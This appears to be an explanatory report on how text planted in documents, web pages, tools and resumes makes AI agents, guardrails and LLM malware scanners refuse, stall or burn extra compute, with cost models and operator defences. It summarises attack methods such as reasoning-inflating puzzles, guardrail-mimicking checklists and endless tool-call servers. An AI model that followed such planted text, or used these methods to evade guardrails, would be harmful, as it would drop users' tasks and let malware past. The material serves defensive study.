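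A check fails open if it lets an item through when it can't finish, and fails closed if it holds the item back. This difference can determine whether the planted text helps the attacker. Suppose a scanner normally catches 90 of 100 malicious packages, but attackers add text that makes it refuse to analyse 40 of them. If it still catches 90% of the remaining 60, then 46 packages get through if the scanner fails open and 6 if it fails closed, compared with 10 without the added text.

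| What happens to refused packages | Caught by the scanner | Let through | Held for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted text, so no refusals | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| The scanner fails open | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| The scanner fails closed | 54 | 6 | 40 |

If the scanner fails open, the planted text lets 36 more malicious packages through. If it fails closed and a person correctly identifies the 40 held packages, only 6 get through, fewer than if the attackers had added no text. This is consistent with ESET's advice, which, according to a summary by the Japanese technology site ITmedia, is to run further checks when an output is missing.

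The same weakness makes it hard to know how often these attacks have worked. A scanner that approves files its model refused to analyze would produce no alert, and its owner might never look at those files again. The lack of confirmed product failures is therefore only weak evidence that none have occurred. Investigators could search old scan logs for refusals and run those files through other tools, if the logs recorded refusals separately from clean results.

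Failing closed protects against malware, but it also lets someone disrupt a company by adding weapons-related text to a harmless package that its developers need. The developers would have to wait until a person had time to check the package.

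## Can injected text slow a task or raise its cost even when the task succeeds?

Injected text can make an agent use many times its usual computation on a task that it still completes correctly. Such a run counts as a full success on a pass-or-fail score, but the user waits longer and whoever pays for the model gets a larger bill. If the operator limits the steps, time or money for each run, the extra computation can also make the task fail because the agent reaches the limit before finishing.

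### What an agent spends

Model providers charge for the tokens a model reads (input) and writes (output). Output includes reasoning tokens, which the model produces while working through a problem and which providers often hide. An agent also makes tool calls, takes time, and occupies shared hardware, such as the memory of the processors (GPUs) that run the model.

The text an agent reads can cost more than the text it writes. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 programming problems, with no attacks. Input tokens made up most of the cost, even with caching, which lowers the price of text the model has recently processed.

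Input grows quickly because the software resends the whole history at every step. Suppose the first prompt has 5,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000. Over n steps, the model reads:

Input tokens = 5,000n + 1,000 × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

A 20-step task uses 290,000 input tokens, and a 50-step task uses 1,475,000, which is about five times as many tokens for 2.5 times as many steps.

A long planted text therefore costs money even if the agent ignores it. If the agent fetches a 10,000-token page in step 3 of the 20-step task, the model reads that page again in each of the 17 remaining steps. This adds 170,000 tokens, or 59% of the task's normal input.

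Costs also vary a lot without an attack. Bai and colleagues ran agents four times on each problem and found that the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Some runs used 30 times as many tokens as others on the same problem. The expensive runs weren't reliably more accurate, and agents in those runs often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. One attacked run that costs twice as much as one clean run is therefore weak evidence that the attack raised the cost.

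### What the attacker has to control

Some of these attacks require only the ability to edit something the agent will read. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) put puzzles in web pages, documents and code repositories. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) also planted text in outside content, but aimed it at the guardrail, a separate model that checks the agent's actions.

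Other attacks need the user or operator to trust the attacker's software. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the attacker runs a tool server that the agent uses. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests a malicious skill installed in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. Both attacks require much more access than poisoning a web page does, and someone who controls a trusted tool can often do worse than waste money, for example by returning false data.

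*Autonomy Comes with Costs*, a Fudan University paper by Luo, Dai and colleagues for USENIX Security 2026, studies an attacker who sends requests directly to a public agent instead of planting text.

| Study | What the attacker controls | Largest reported increase | What increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OverThink* | A web page, document or file | 46 times | Average reasoning tokens |
| *From Shield to Target* | A web page, file or message | 148 times | Time for the single slowest guardrail check |
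| *Clawdrain* | An installed skill | 16 times | Median input tokens |
| *Beyond Max Tokens* | A tool server | 658 times | Average output tokens |
| *Autonomy Comes with Costs* | Requests to a public agent | No comparable ratio | Memory or disk space used |

Each multiple measures something different, so they don't show which attack is the most damaging.

### Puzzles hidden in web pages

The planted text in OverThink contains a puzzle and a reason to solve it before answering the user. Puzzles with many small steps that the model could check worked best. Three models averaged 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku, but only 8,923 on a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models backtrack more when they can verify each step.

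The tests covered nine models and several kinds of question. OpenAI's o1 normally used 160 reasoning tokens on questions from SQuAD, but it used 7,440, or 46 times as many, when the text contained a puzzle. On FreshQA, a set of factual questions, its usage rose from 570 to 7,150 tokens, or 13 times as many. The puzzle added roughly 7,000 tokens in both cases. The multiple is larger for SQuAD mainly because its questions normally needed so little reasoning.

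Accuracy fell only slightly, by an average of about 2 percentage points across 45 combinations of model and question type. The drop was larger on a set of murder mysteries, where accuracy fell for eight of the nine models and by nearly 6 points on average. Each model answered only 50 mysteries, so the change for any one model could be due to chance, but the puzzle may sometimes have caused a wrong answer.

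Coding agents also used more tokens, though they still passed all their tests. OpenCode, running the model Kimi K2.6, went from 722 reasoning tokens to 9,175 when the puzzle was in a skill file. Claude Code's reasoning rose only from 225 tokens to 622, but its output rose from about 2,500 tokens to 10,500. The agents wrote extra files to solve the puzzle, so a tester who counted only reasoning tokens would have missed most of the increase.

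A defence can remove this extra reasoning but cause wrong answers. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o remove irrelevant text from documents before another model read them. When the puzzle was mixed with useful facts, this returned the amount of reasoning to normal, but accuracy was 30% or 40% (the paper gives both figures), compared with 60% without an attack.

*OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar attack on agents that take many steps. Injected text leads the agent to the attacker's web page, which contains a hard problem and instructions that prolong the agent's reasoning in later steps. The attack increased reasoning tokens up to 10-fold with little change in accuracy. However, the main analysis assumes the attacker has full access to the model, which few real attackers would have.

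OTora counts an early refusal as a success for the defence because the agent stops using resources. AgentDojo would count the same refusal as a failed user task. A study that measures only resource use can therefore rate an agent as well defended even when attacks often keep it from finishing its users' tasks.

### Tools that require unnecessary work

The malicious server in *Beyond Max Tokens* withholds the real result until the agent has made several calls, each containing a long, useless list. The researchers tested six models in a simulator on tasks that normally need one tool.

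The 658-fold increase was for Mistral Large on one of two benchmarks, where average output rose from 87 tokens to 57,255. The smallest increase, about 66-fold, was for Seed-32B on the other benchmark, where output rose from 1,298 tokens to 85,037. At the same price per token, the attack on Seed-32B would have produced a larger bill despite the smaller multiple.

Most tasks still succeeded. Depending on the model and benchmark, the attack worked and the agent still completed the user's task in 76% to 96% of cases. Without an attack, agents completed 84% to 100% of tasks. The difference for each model was 2 to 19 percentage points. It could include cases where the attack didn't work as well as cases where the task failed.

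The attack also slowed work unrelated to the malicious server. Each unfinished conversation takes up GPU memory, and peak use of the memory reserved for conversations rose from below 1% in most clean tests to between 35% and 74% during the attack. A harmless job on the same machines ran at about half its normal speed on average. In the worst case, its speed fell from 5,093 tokens per second to 1,738.

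Dong and colleagues tried a similar design in a working copy of OpenClaw and found much smaller relative increases. Median input rose by a factor of 2.7 to 16.4 across three models. The increases were smaller partly because an ordinary OpenClaw request already used 13,000 to 61,000 input tokens. Some agents also wrote short scripts to produce the lists instead of writing out every item.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the estimated cost of a request rose from about 2 cents to 29 cents, although the model wrote only 1,273 tokens. Nearly all the extra cost came from rereading input. About 90% of that input was cached, and Dong and colleagues describe their prices as upper bounds, so the actual cost was probably lower.

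Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the worst result for the user. Under the strongest version of the attack, it used about 310,000 input tokens, five times the normal amount, and didn't return the expected answer. The request cost an estimated $1.01, compared with 19 cents for an ordinary one. A study that measured costs only for successful tasks would have excluded this run.

### Text that traps the guardrail

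Guardrail models mostly ignore the kind of puzzle used in OverThink, because their job is to assess text, not to solve problems in it. In one comparison, OverThink's puzzles lengthened a guardrail's reasoning by only 15%. The attack in *From Shield to Target* instead imitates the guardrail's safety checklist and adds categories, which the guardrail fills in as part of its assessment.

The researchers developed the text on one openly available guardrail model and tested it on that model and seven others. The models' reasoning became 13 to 63 times longer. The planted text reads as a fluent safety checklist, and a conventional injection detector rated it harmless, with a score close to zero.

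The 148-fold slowdown occurred in a system where several agents passed messages to one another. One guardrail check took 730.8 seconds instead of the usual time of about 5 seconds. Text planted in those messages slowed checks 8-fold on average, so most checks were affected much less than the slowest one.

A single slow check can delay other agents. In one arrangement, four agents shared a guardrail that handled their requests one at a time. When one agent received poisoned content, the others, which hadn't read it, waited between 113 and 146 seconds, and the system's throughput fell by 23.3%.

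The researchers estimate that a poisoned README file could raise a coding agent's total time on security checks from 138 seconds to 59 minutes. The 59-minute figure appears to be a projection, since it matches 15 checks of 9.2 seconds each, multiplied by the average increase in tokens. That average may also be unreliable, because the paper describes 20 tasks but its results table includes only three for the README attack. Even so, the file would affect every later agent that read it.

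A time limit on each check shortens the delay, but the operator must then choose whether the guardrail allows an action (fails open) or blocks it (fails closed) when a check times out. The researchers tested a shopping agent on ten tasks, with a limit of 30 seconds per check. The agent completed five tasks without an attack. Under attack, it completed six when the guardrail failed open and three when it failed closed, though ten tasks are too few to show that these differences are real. When the guardrail failed open, the agent submitted a payment in a run where ten checks had timed out. When it failed closed, the guardrail blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions.

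### Filling the memory or disk

An agent can also run out of ordinary computing resources. Luo and colleagues tested 20 widely used open-source agents and found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of them. Attackers could use these to exhaust the agent's memory or disk space.

The right limit on an agent's data depends on whether the agent keeps that data for one reply, for the whole conversation, or indefinitely. One agent allowed about ten turns per conversation and stopped each download after 30 seconds, which limited a file to roughly 300 MB. But it kept the files after the conversation ended, so an attacker could start new conversations and download more. If the server had 90 GB free, about 300 downloads of that size would fill it, even if every conversation stayed within the limits.

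Planted text might cause some of the same downloads, but the attacker would have to wait for agents to read it. The study doesn't establish how well that would work.

### How extra cost makes a task fail

Suppose an agent normally needs 20 steps and the operator stops every run after 50. The agent can still finish if an injection adds up to 30 steps. If the injection adds more, the task fails, even if the agent never obeys the attacker and would eventually have returned a correct answer.

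The table shows the earlier formula's results for three possible caps, assuming each extra step adds as much text as an ordinary one.

| Maximum steps | Extra steps the task can absorb | Maximum input tokens | Compared with a normal run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 425,000 | 1.5 times |
| 50 | 30 | 1,475,000 | 5.1 times |
| 100 | 80 | 5,450,000 | 18.8 times |

A tighter cap reduces how much money an attacker can waste but makes it easier for the attacker to stop the task. The tightest cap may also stop tasks when there is no attack, because the number of steps varies from run to run. Luo and colleagues similarly note that strict storage limits could prevent an agent from downloading all the documents it needs for a literature review.

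A cap on steps does little against an injected puzzle that makes the model reason longer within one step. Stopping that requires a limit on tokens or time, which can also end a legitimate task. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, limits on tokens and tool calls reduced the largest possible bill, but the attack still worked against most models within those limits.

When a run reaches its cap, someone still has to pay for the unfinished work. Retrying may double the bill without producing an answer if the agent reads the same planted text again. A separate limit for each tool or document might help, because the software could stop using the expensive source and let the agent continue with the others, but the agent still couldn't finish a task that depends on that source.

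### What to report beside pass or fail

A tester can combine cost and task completion by measuring success within a fixed budget:

Success within budget = runs that complete the user's task without exceeding the budget ÷ all runs

The budget can be set in money, steps or time, but it should be the same with and without the attack. In the invented example below, an agent completes 90 of 100 tasks in both conditions. Without the attack, every run costs 10 cents. Under attack, ten of the successful runs cost $2 each, and the other 90 runs still cost 10 cents each.

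| Measure | Without attack | Under attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Median cost | $0.10 | $0.10 | 1 |
| Average cost | $0.10 | $0.29 | 2.9 |
| 95th percentile of cost | $0.10 | $2.00 | 20 |
| Tasks completed within $0.50 | 90% | 80% | 0.89 |

The completion rate and median cost show no harm, but the average cost nearly tripled. The 95th percentile shows how expensive the worst runs were, and the rate of success within 50 cents shows how many users would lose their results if the operator imposed that budget.

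Testers should report the same figures for time, since a slow run isn't always expensive. They should also give the actual amounts beside the ratios, because a tiny cost may multiply many times and still matter less than a small increase in a large one. The totals should also include failed runs, the guardrail's costs, and any delay to other work on the same system.

Estimating upper percentiles takes more runs than estimating an average. A tester needs 59 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one from the most expensive 5%. With four runs per task, as in the study by Bai and colleagues, that chance is less than 19%.

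## How should the loss count in a decision to deploy?

An operator can estimate the cost of the work an agent will lose to injected text by multiplying four numbers:

Expected loss = items handled × share that carry injected text × added chance of failure × cost of a failure

Suppose an agent handles 100,000 emails a year and 1% of them carry injected text. If the text raises the chance of failure by 20 percentage points and each failure costs $5 to fix, the agent will fail on 200 extra emails a year, at a cost of $1,000. The calculation uses the increase in the chance of failure because the agent would have failed on some of those emails anyway. It covers only lost work, so theft and unauthorised payments need a separate estimate.

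Operators usually know the first number, and researchers have measured the second and third in a few settings. The fourth depends almost entirely on what the agent is for.

### How often agents meet injected text

Some of the best exposure figures come from job applications. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 resumes from the recruiting company hireEZ for text that software can extract but a human reader can't see. Their detector flagged 2,030 of them, or about 1%.

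Hand checks suggested that about 14% of the flags were false alarms, which would lower the share to roughly 0.9%. Zhang and colleagues still call 1% a conservative lower bound, because the detector can also miss hidden text. They found no hidden text in 100 resumes that two detectors had cleared, but a sample of that size can't rule out hidden text in as many as 3% of cleared resumes. The true share could be up to about four times the published one.

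Most of this text wouldn't stop an AI screener. More than 90% of the flagged resumes contained hidden professional content, such as lists of skills, but no instructions. That leaves about 140 resumes with an instruction, or one in 1,400 overall. *ResumeShield* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on resume screening, notes that invented qualifications can work more reliably than instructions, because many systems sort a resume into fields before scoring it. Applicants also want a good rating, not a refusal. An operator worried about abandoned tasks should start from 0.07% or less, not 1%.

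The rate also changes over time. In the dataset with the longer history, it stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025.

Injected text is much rarer on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses collected in October 2025 and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million. These pages were on only 285 of 24.8 million hosts. The search relied on known phrases, so it would have missed unfamiliar wording and most other languages.

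The web injections are more relevant to lost work than the resumes are. Khodayari and colleagues added results from two other search services and sorted all 15,387 injections by purpose. They classed 8,894 as attempts to disrupt or degrade an AI system and only 13 as attempts to steal data. The most common template is an instruction to return random numbers, and another is an instruction to end with an error. Site owners themselves placed most of the injections, often to interfere with software that copies their pages.

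An average over the whole web can be a poor guide for a particular agent. About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, technical data that a server sends with a page, so an agent that reads only the page's text would never see them. Injections were generally rarer on popular sites, but even among some popular sites, rates were higher for job listings and shopping. Two-thirds of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then, so an agent that reads one affected site every day could encounter the same injection each time.

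Google also scanned the public web and found that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't say what share of pages contained them, so an operator can't calculate an exposure rate from the increase. Neither web study covers private email and calendars, where many agents work.

### Why benchmark losses don't transfer

Khodayari and colleagues also asked 13 models to summarise 100 pages containing the injected text they had found, with each page presented in four formats. In 3.9% of runs on plain text, the models followed the injected instruction instead of summarising the page. The rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% in the formats that kept more of the page's structure.

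At 8 affected pages per million, a rate of 3.9% means about one lost summary for every three million pages. This doesn't count summaries that the injected text made worse but didn't replace. The models also failed on about a quarter of the pages in the rawest format, but Khodayari and colleagues attribute this to long pages that exceeded the models' context windows. They didn't test clean copies of the pages, so they didn't directly measure how much the injected text raised the chance of failure.

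The losses of up to 59 percentage points in the AgentDojo tests occurred under conditions very different from those on the open web. The tests place the injected text where the agent has to read it, so exposure is 100%. Researchers also wrote or selected that text because it works, while much of the injected text on the web is a crude order not aimed at any particular agent.

The operator's tasks may be easier or harder than the benchmark's, and the software around the agent may handle a bad document differently. A benchmark loss is therefore an estimate of only the third number, for one agent and one kind of attack. Applying it to every item the agent handles would greatly overstate the loss from background exposure.

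Background text can also make an agent look safer than it is. Search Engine Journal reports a 2026 study by Torrielli and colleagues in which hidden instructions to refuse a peer review worked more than 98% of the time on both ChatGPT and Gemini. An operator who used 3.9% for text written to stop that task would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 25.

### When someone wants the work to stop

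A deliberate attacker can raise exposure as well as the chance of failure. Infosecurity Magazine describes two campaigns, documented by the security company Zscaler, in which attackers manipulated search rankings to make AI agents more likely to find their pages. Those attackers wanted money or credibility for a fake site, but the same method would work for someone who wanted agents to fail. An attacker who can submit documents directly to a queue can raise exposure more easily, by sending more of them.

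The share of poisoned items last year therefore says little about what an attacker could do next week. For a deliberate attack, the operator can make a second estimate:

Loss from one attack = items that meet the text before someone intervenes × added chance of failure × cost of a failure

Suppose 200 requests an hour all lead an agent to the same supplier's page, and someone plants text on the page that stops 90% of them. If the operator notices after two hours, 360 requests will have failed, compared with 12,960 if it takes three days. How quickly the operator detects the attack matters far more here than the background rate. An agent that loses only a few dollars a year to stray text could still be a poor choice for a job that a rival has reason to disrupt.

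To compare this figure with the first estimate, the operator has to multiply it by the number of such attacks expected in a year. Nobody has published a reliable rate for them, so it's more useful to ask how large an attack the organisation could survive.

### One poisoned document in a batch

Software often gives a model several documents at once to save time. Suppose an operator has 10,000 documents in 500 batches of 20, and 50 of the documents (0.5%) contain text that makes the model abandon its task. If these poisoned documents are spread at random, about 9.5% of batches (1 − 0.995²⁰) will contain at least one and fail. That leaves about 950 documents unprocessed, of which about 900 are harmless.

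If the software sets aside only the poisoned documents, 50 go unprocessed. The model resists injection equally well in both designs, but the first loses 19 times as much work.

| Share of documents poisoned | Unprocessed, one at a time | Batches of 5 | Batches of 20 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.35% | 1.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% |

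Random placement is close to the worst case for 50 documents containing injections. An attacker who could put one in each of 50 batches would stop 1,000 documents, only slightly more than chance would. If all 50 came from one sender and arrived together, they would stop three or four batches, or at most 80 documents. Grouping documents by sender before making batches would limit the damage from any one sender.

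The example also assumes that every poisoned document stops the model. If each did so only 3.9% of the time, as the web text did in plain form, the batches would lose about 39 documents instead of 950.

An operator can recover most of the loss by rerunning failed batches one document at a time. This takes about 950 extra runs and gets the roughly 900 harmless documents processed. Rerunning the batches unchanged would mostly repeat the failures.

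### What a failure costs

The same number of failures can do far more harm in one deployment than in another. Suppose three agents each handle 10,000 items, 0.5% of the items carry injected text, and that text raises the chance of failure on those items by 30 percentage points. Each agent then fails 15 extra times. The costs below are invented.

| Deployment | Cost if the agent reports the failure | Cost if nobody notices | 15 reported failures | 15 silent failures |
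|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping assistant | $1: the user searches for herself | $10: she buys a worse product | $15 | $150 |
| Claims queue | $30: a clerk handles the claim a day late | $320: the claim waits 30 days | $450 | $4,800 |
| Malware scanner | $50: an analyst checks the package | $20,000: the company installs malware | $750 | $300,000 |

The claims figures assume $20 for a clerk's time and $10 for each day of delay. A reported failure costs less mainly because someone can act on it that day. Halving the silent failures in the claims queue would save $2,400, while reporting all 15 would save $4,350 without preventing any of them.

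Silent failures also distort the estimate. An operator who counts an empty reply as "nothing found" will record a failure rate that is too low and may expand the deployment because of it.

With the malware scanner, unlike the other two, the injected text usually comes from the file's author, who wants the scanner to fail, so it fails on the files it most needs to catch. The operator therefore needs to use the average harm among files that make the scanner fail, which may be hundreds of times higher than the average across all files.

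### Failing open and failing closed

Whether an unfinished check should fail open or closed depends on what each mistake would cost. Failing closed is better when:

Chance that an unfinished item is harmful × harm of letting it through > cost of holding it

With the malware scanner's figures, holding a package costs $50 and letting malware through costs $20,000. The threshold is 50 ÷ 20,000, so the scanner should hold unfinished packages if more than one in 400 is malicious.

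A package that the scanner fails to finish checking can be much more likely to be malicious than the average package, because injected text causes some of the failures. Suppose 100 packages in 100,000 are malicious and 40 of those contain text that makes the scanner refuse. The scanner also fails on 0.5% of harmless packages, or about 500, because of timeouts and other ordinary faults. Of the 540 unfinished packages, 40 (7.4%) are malicious, which is 74 times the overall rate. Checking all 540 by hand would cost $27,000, and letting them through would cost $800,000.

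A shopping assistant may have good reason to fail open. If a filter that checks product reviews times out, stopping costs the user $1, while a misleading review costs her at most $10. The assistant should use the review unless more than one in ten of the reviews left unchecked by a timeout are misleading. This changes if the assistant can also make payments, because the worst outcome is then much worse than a bad purchase.

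If an insurer's fraud check fails and a manual review costs $30, the review is worth its cost when the chance of fraud is above 6% for a $500 claim, or above 0.06% for a $50,000 claim. The insurer could therefore pay small claims immediately and hold large ones for review. A fraudster who learned of this rule could send several small claims, so the insurer would also need to watch for repeated failed checks on claims from the same person.

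Failing closed works only if someone can review the held items. If reviewers can check 200 items a day, an attacker who submits 1,000 poisoned ones takes up five days of their time, and genuine customers have to wait. Separate queues for different senders, or a limit on held items per sender, would keep the attacker from delaying everyone else.

### What operators can do

The software should record why a run ended, with separate labels for "completed", "refused", "timed out" and "blocked by a filter". Only a completed check should count as a clean result. A refusal is then a reason to send the item to a person or another tool.

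People may review items less carefully if they are sent too many. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Anthropic later added a sandbox, which restricts what the agent can reach, and the number of requests fell by 84%. An operator can similarly send reviewers only the refusals that a single retry and a simpler tool haven't resolved.

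To quarantine only the resumes or other items that contain injections, an operator has to identify them first. Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 resumes, 100 of which contained confirmed injections. DataSentinel caught 87, but it also flagged more than 9,000 harmless resumes, so an operator who quarantined everything it flagged would have fewer than 1,000 left to process. PromptGuard and PromptArmor caught only 5 and 7, with about as many false alarms.

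Looking for hidden text is more promising than looking for suspicious words. Zhang and colleagues' main detector first checks for tiny or background-coloured text, then has a language model judge only those passages. Scanning all the resumes this way would cost about $20. The researchers couldn't compare it fairly with the other three detectors because they had used it to choose the 100 poisoned resumes. It also can't catch visible instructions.

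Before retrying, the operator should remove the planted text from everything the agent will load again. The Wikipedia agent kept failing because its saved history contained the refusal string. Anthropic warns that an injection in an agent's memory, project files or saved state is loaded again each time the agent starts. If the software saved the agent's state before each outside document arrived, it could return to a clean copy without losing everything the agent has learned.

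Retries also need a limit. A security researcher quoted by ReversingLabs, a software security company, warns that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, partly because failed steps repeat. If the agent, its tool and the service behind the tool each make up to four attempts, one failing request can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls. The limit should therefore apply to the whole request rather than to each layer separately.

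A sudden increase in refusals can reveal a deliberate attack. An agent that handles 500 documents an hour and normally refuses 0.5% of them will average 2.5 refusals an hour. If refusals are independent, ten or more in one hour would happen by chance about once in 150 days of continuous operation. Ordinary refusals probably cluster, so the operator should use past data to set the alarm threshold and count refusals separately for each source. Running a few tasks with known answers every hour would also catch failures that don't show up as refusals.

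Important work needs a fallback that doesn't use a language model, because a second model may stop at the same document, as the tests of blocker documents showed. A malware team can fall back on scanners that match known patterns, and a claims office can use a fixed form and a clerk. The fallback may handle only a fraction of the normal load, so the operator should decide beforehand which items to handle first.

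Security measures can themselves make a service less available. The first version of Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates the agent from the user's own computer. If the virtual machine failed to start, the product stopped working. Anthropic moved the part that talks to the user out of the virtual machine and left code execution inside, so the agent could still respond and help find the fault. Anthropic says this had minimal effect on security.

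### What guidance and developers report

In August, the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026) released its current ranking of security risks for language-model applications. Prompt injection is first and "unbounded consumption" is sixth (SC Media, *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*). Prompt injection kept first place even though OWASP has recorded relatively few incidents (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*).

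OWASP's 2025 list covers denial of service mainly under unbounded consumption, ranked tenth. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* defines the risk as a user's ability to run a model excessively and without control, and lists lost service and lost money among the results. This category fits the puzzles and endless tool calls that raise an agent's costs. It fits refusals poorly, because an agent that refuses at once usually consumes less than one that finishes the job. An operator who relied on the category to find availability problems could set a spending limit and still miss these refusals.

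OWASP (2025) also has a list for agents, and illustrates its first entry, "agent goal hijack", with hidden prompts that made AI assistants silently leak data. The list recommends "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. This can also save legitimate work, because an agent that can't send money or delete files has less reason to stop when it sees a suspicious instruction.

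NIST's taxonomy includes indirect prompt injections that attack availability, but the agent hijacking advice from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation covers how to measure attack success, not lost work.

Developers' figures can have the same limitation. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt in one benchmark, and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. These figures help estimate the risk of a hijacking, but they don't show how many user tasks the model completed while resisting. Sehwag and colleagues separately tested the same model on AgentDojo tasks and found a loss of about 4 percentage points.

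A buyer should check the system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, for three rates measured on the same tasks: completion without an attack, completion under attack, and attack success. If the rate of completion under attack is missing, the buyer can run a small test by planting hostile text in each of, say, 300 tasks that the agent completes reliably. If the agent still completes all of them, the added chance of failure from that kind of text is probably below 1%.

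The operator would have to repeat the test as models and attacks change. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company can't solve indirect injection once and then move on.

### Lost work compared with theft

Theft and irreversible actions should usually count for more than lost work, because a user can ask for a summary again but can't undo a leak. The security company Forcepoint found that an injection's impact grows with the agent's privileges, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

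A simple calculation often supports this ranking. Suppose 0.1% of attacks on an agent succeed and each theft costs $5,000, while 5% of attacked tasks fail and each failure costs $20. The expected loss per attacked task is then $5 from theft and $1 from lost work.

The ranking can reverse if the operator limits what the agent can do. With a $500 cap on transfers, the expected loss from theft falls to 50 cents, half the cost of the lost work. Anthropic divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, and puts most of its engineering effort into limiting the damage. As that damage shrinks, unfinished tasks make up a larger share of the remaining loss. The same is true when a model already resists nearly every attack.

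Availability is also a safety property when people depend on the agent. If an agent that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations stops for a morning, a patient could take two drugs that should never be combined, a harm as irreversible as a leaked code. Stopping a fraud monitor or malware scanner can also let someone steal money or data from the systems it protects.

The loss may fall on someone other than the operator. A delayed benefits claim might cost the office $30 in staff time and lead to the claimant losing her home. If the estimate includes only the office's expenses, it will favour an agent that stops often and a small team to handle the held claims. Including the claimant's loss could justify a larger team, a faster fallback, or leaving urgent claims with people from the start.
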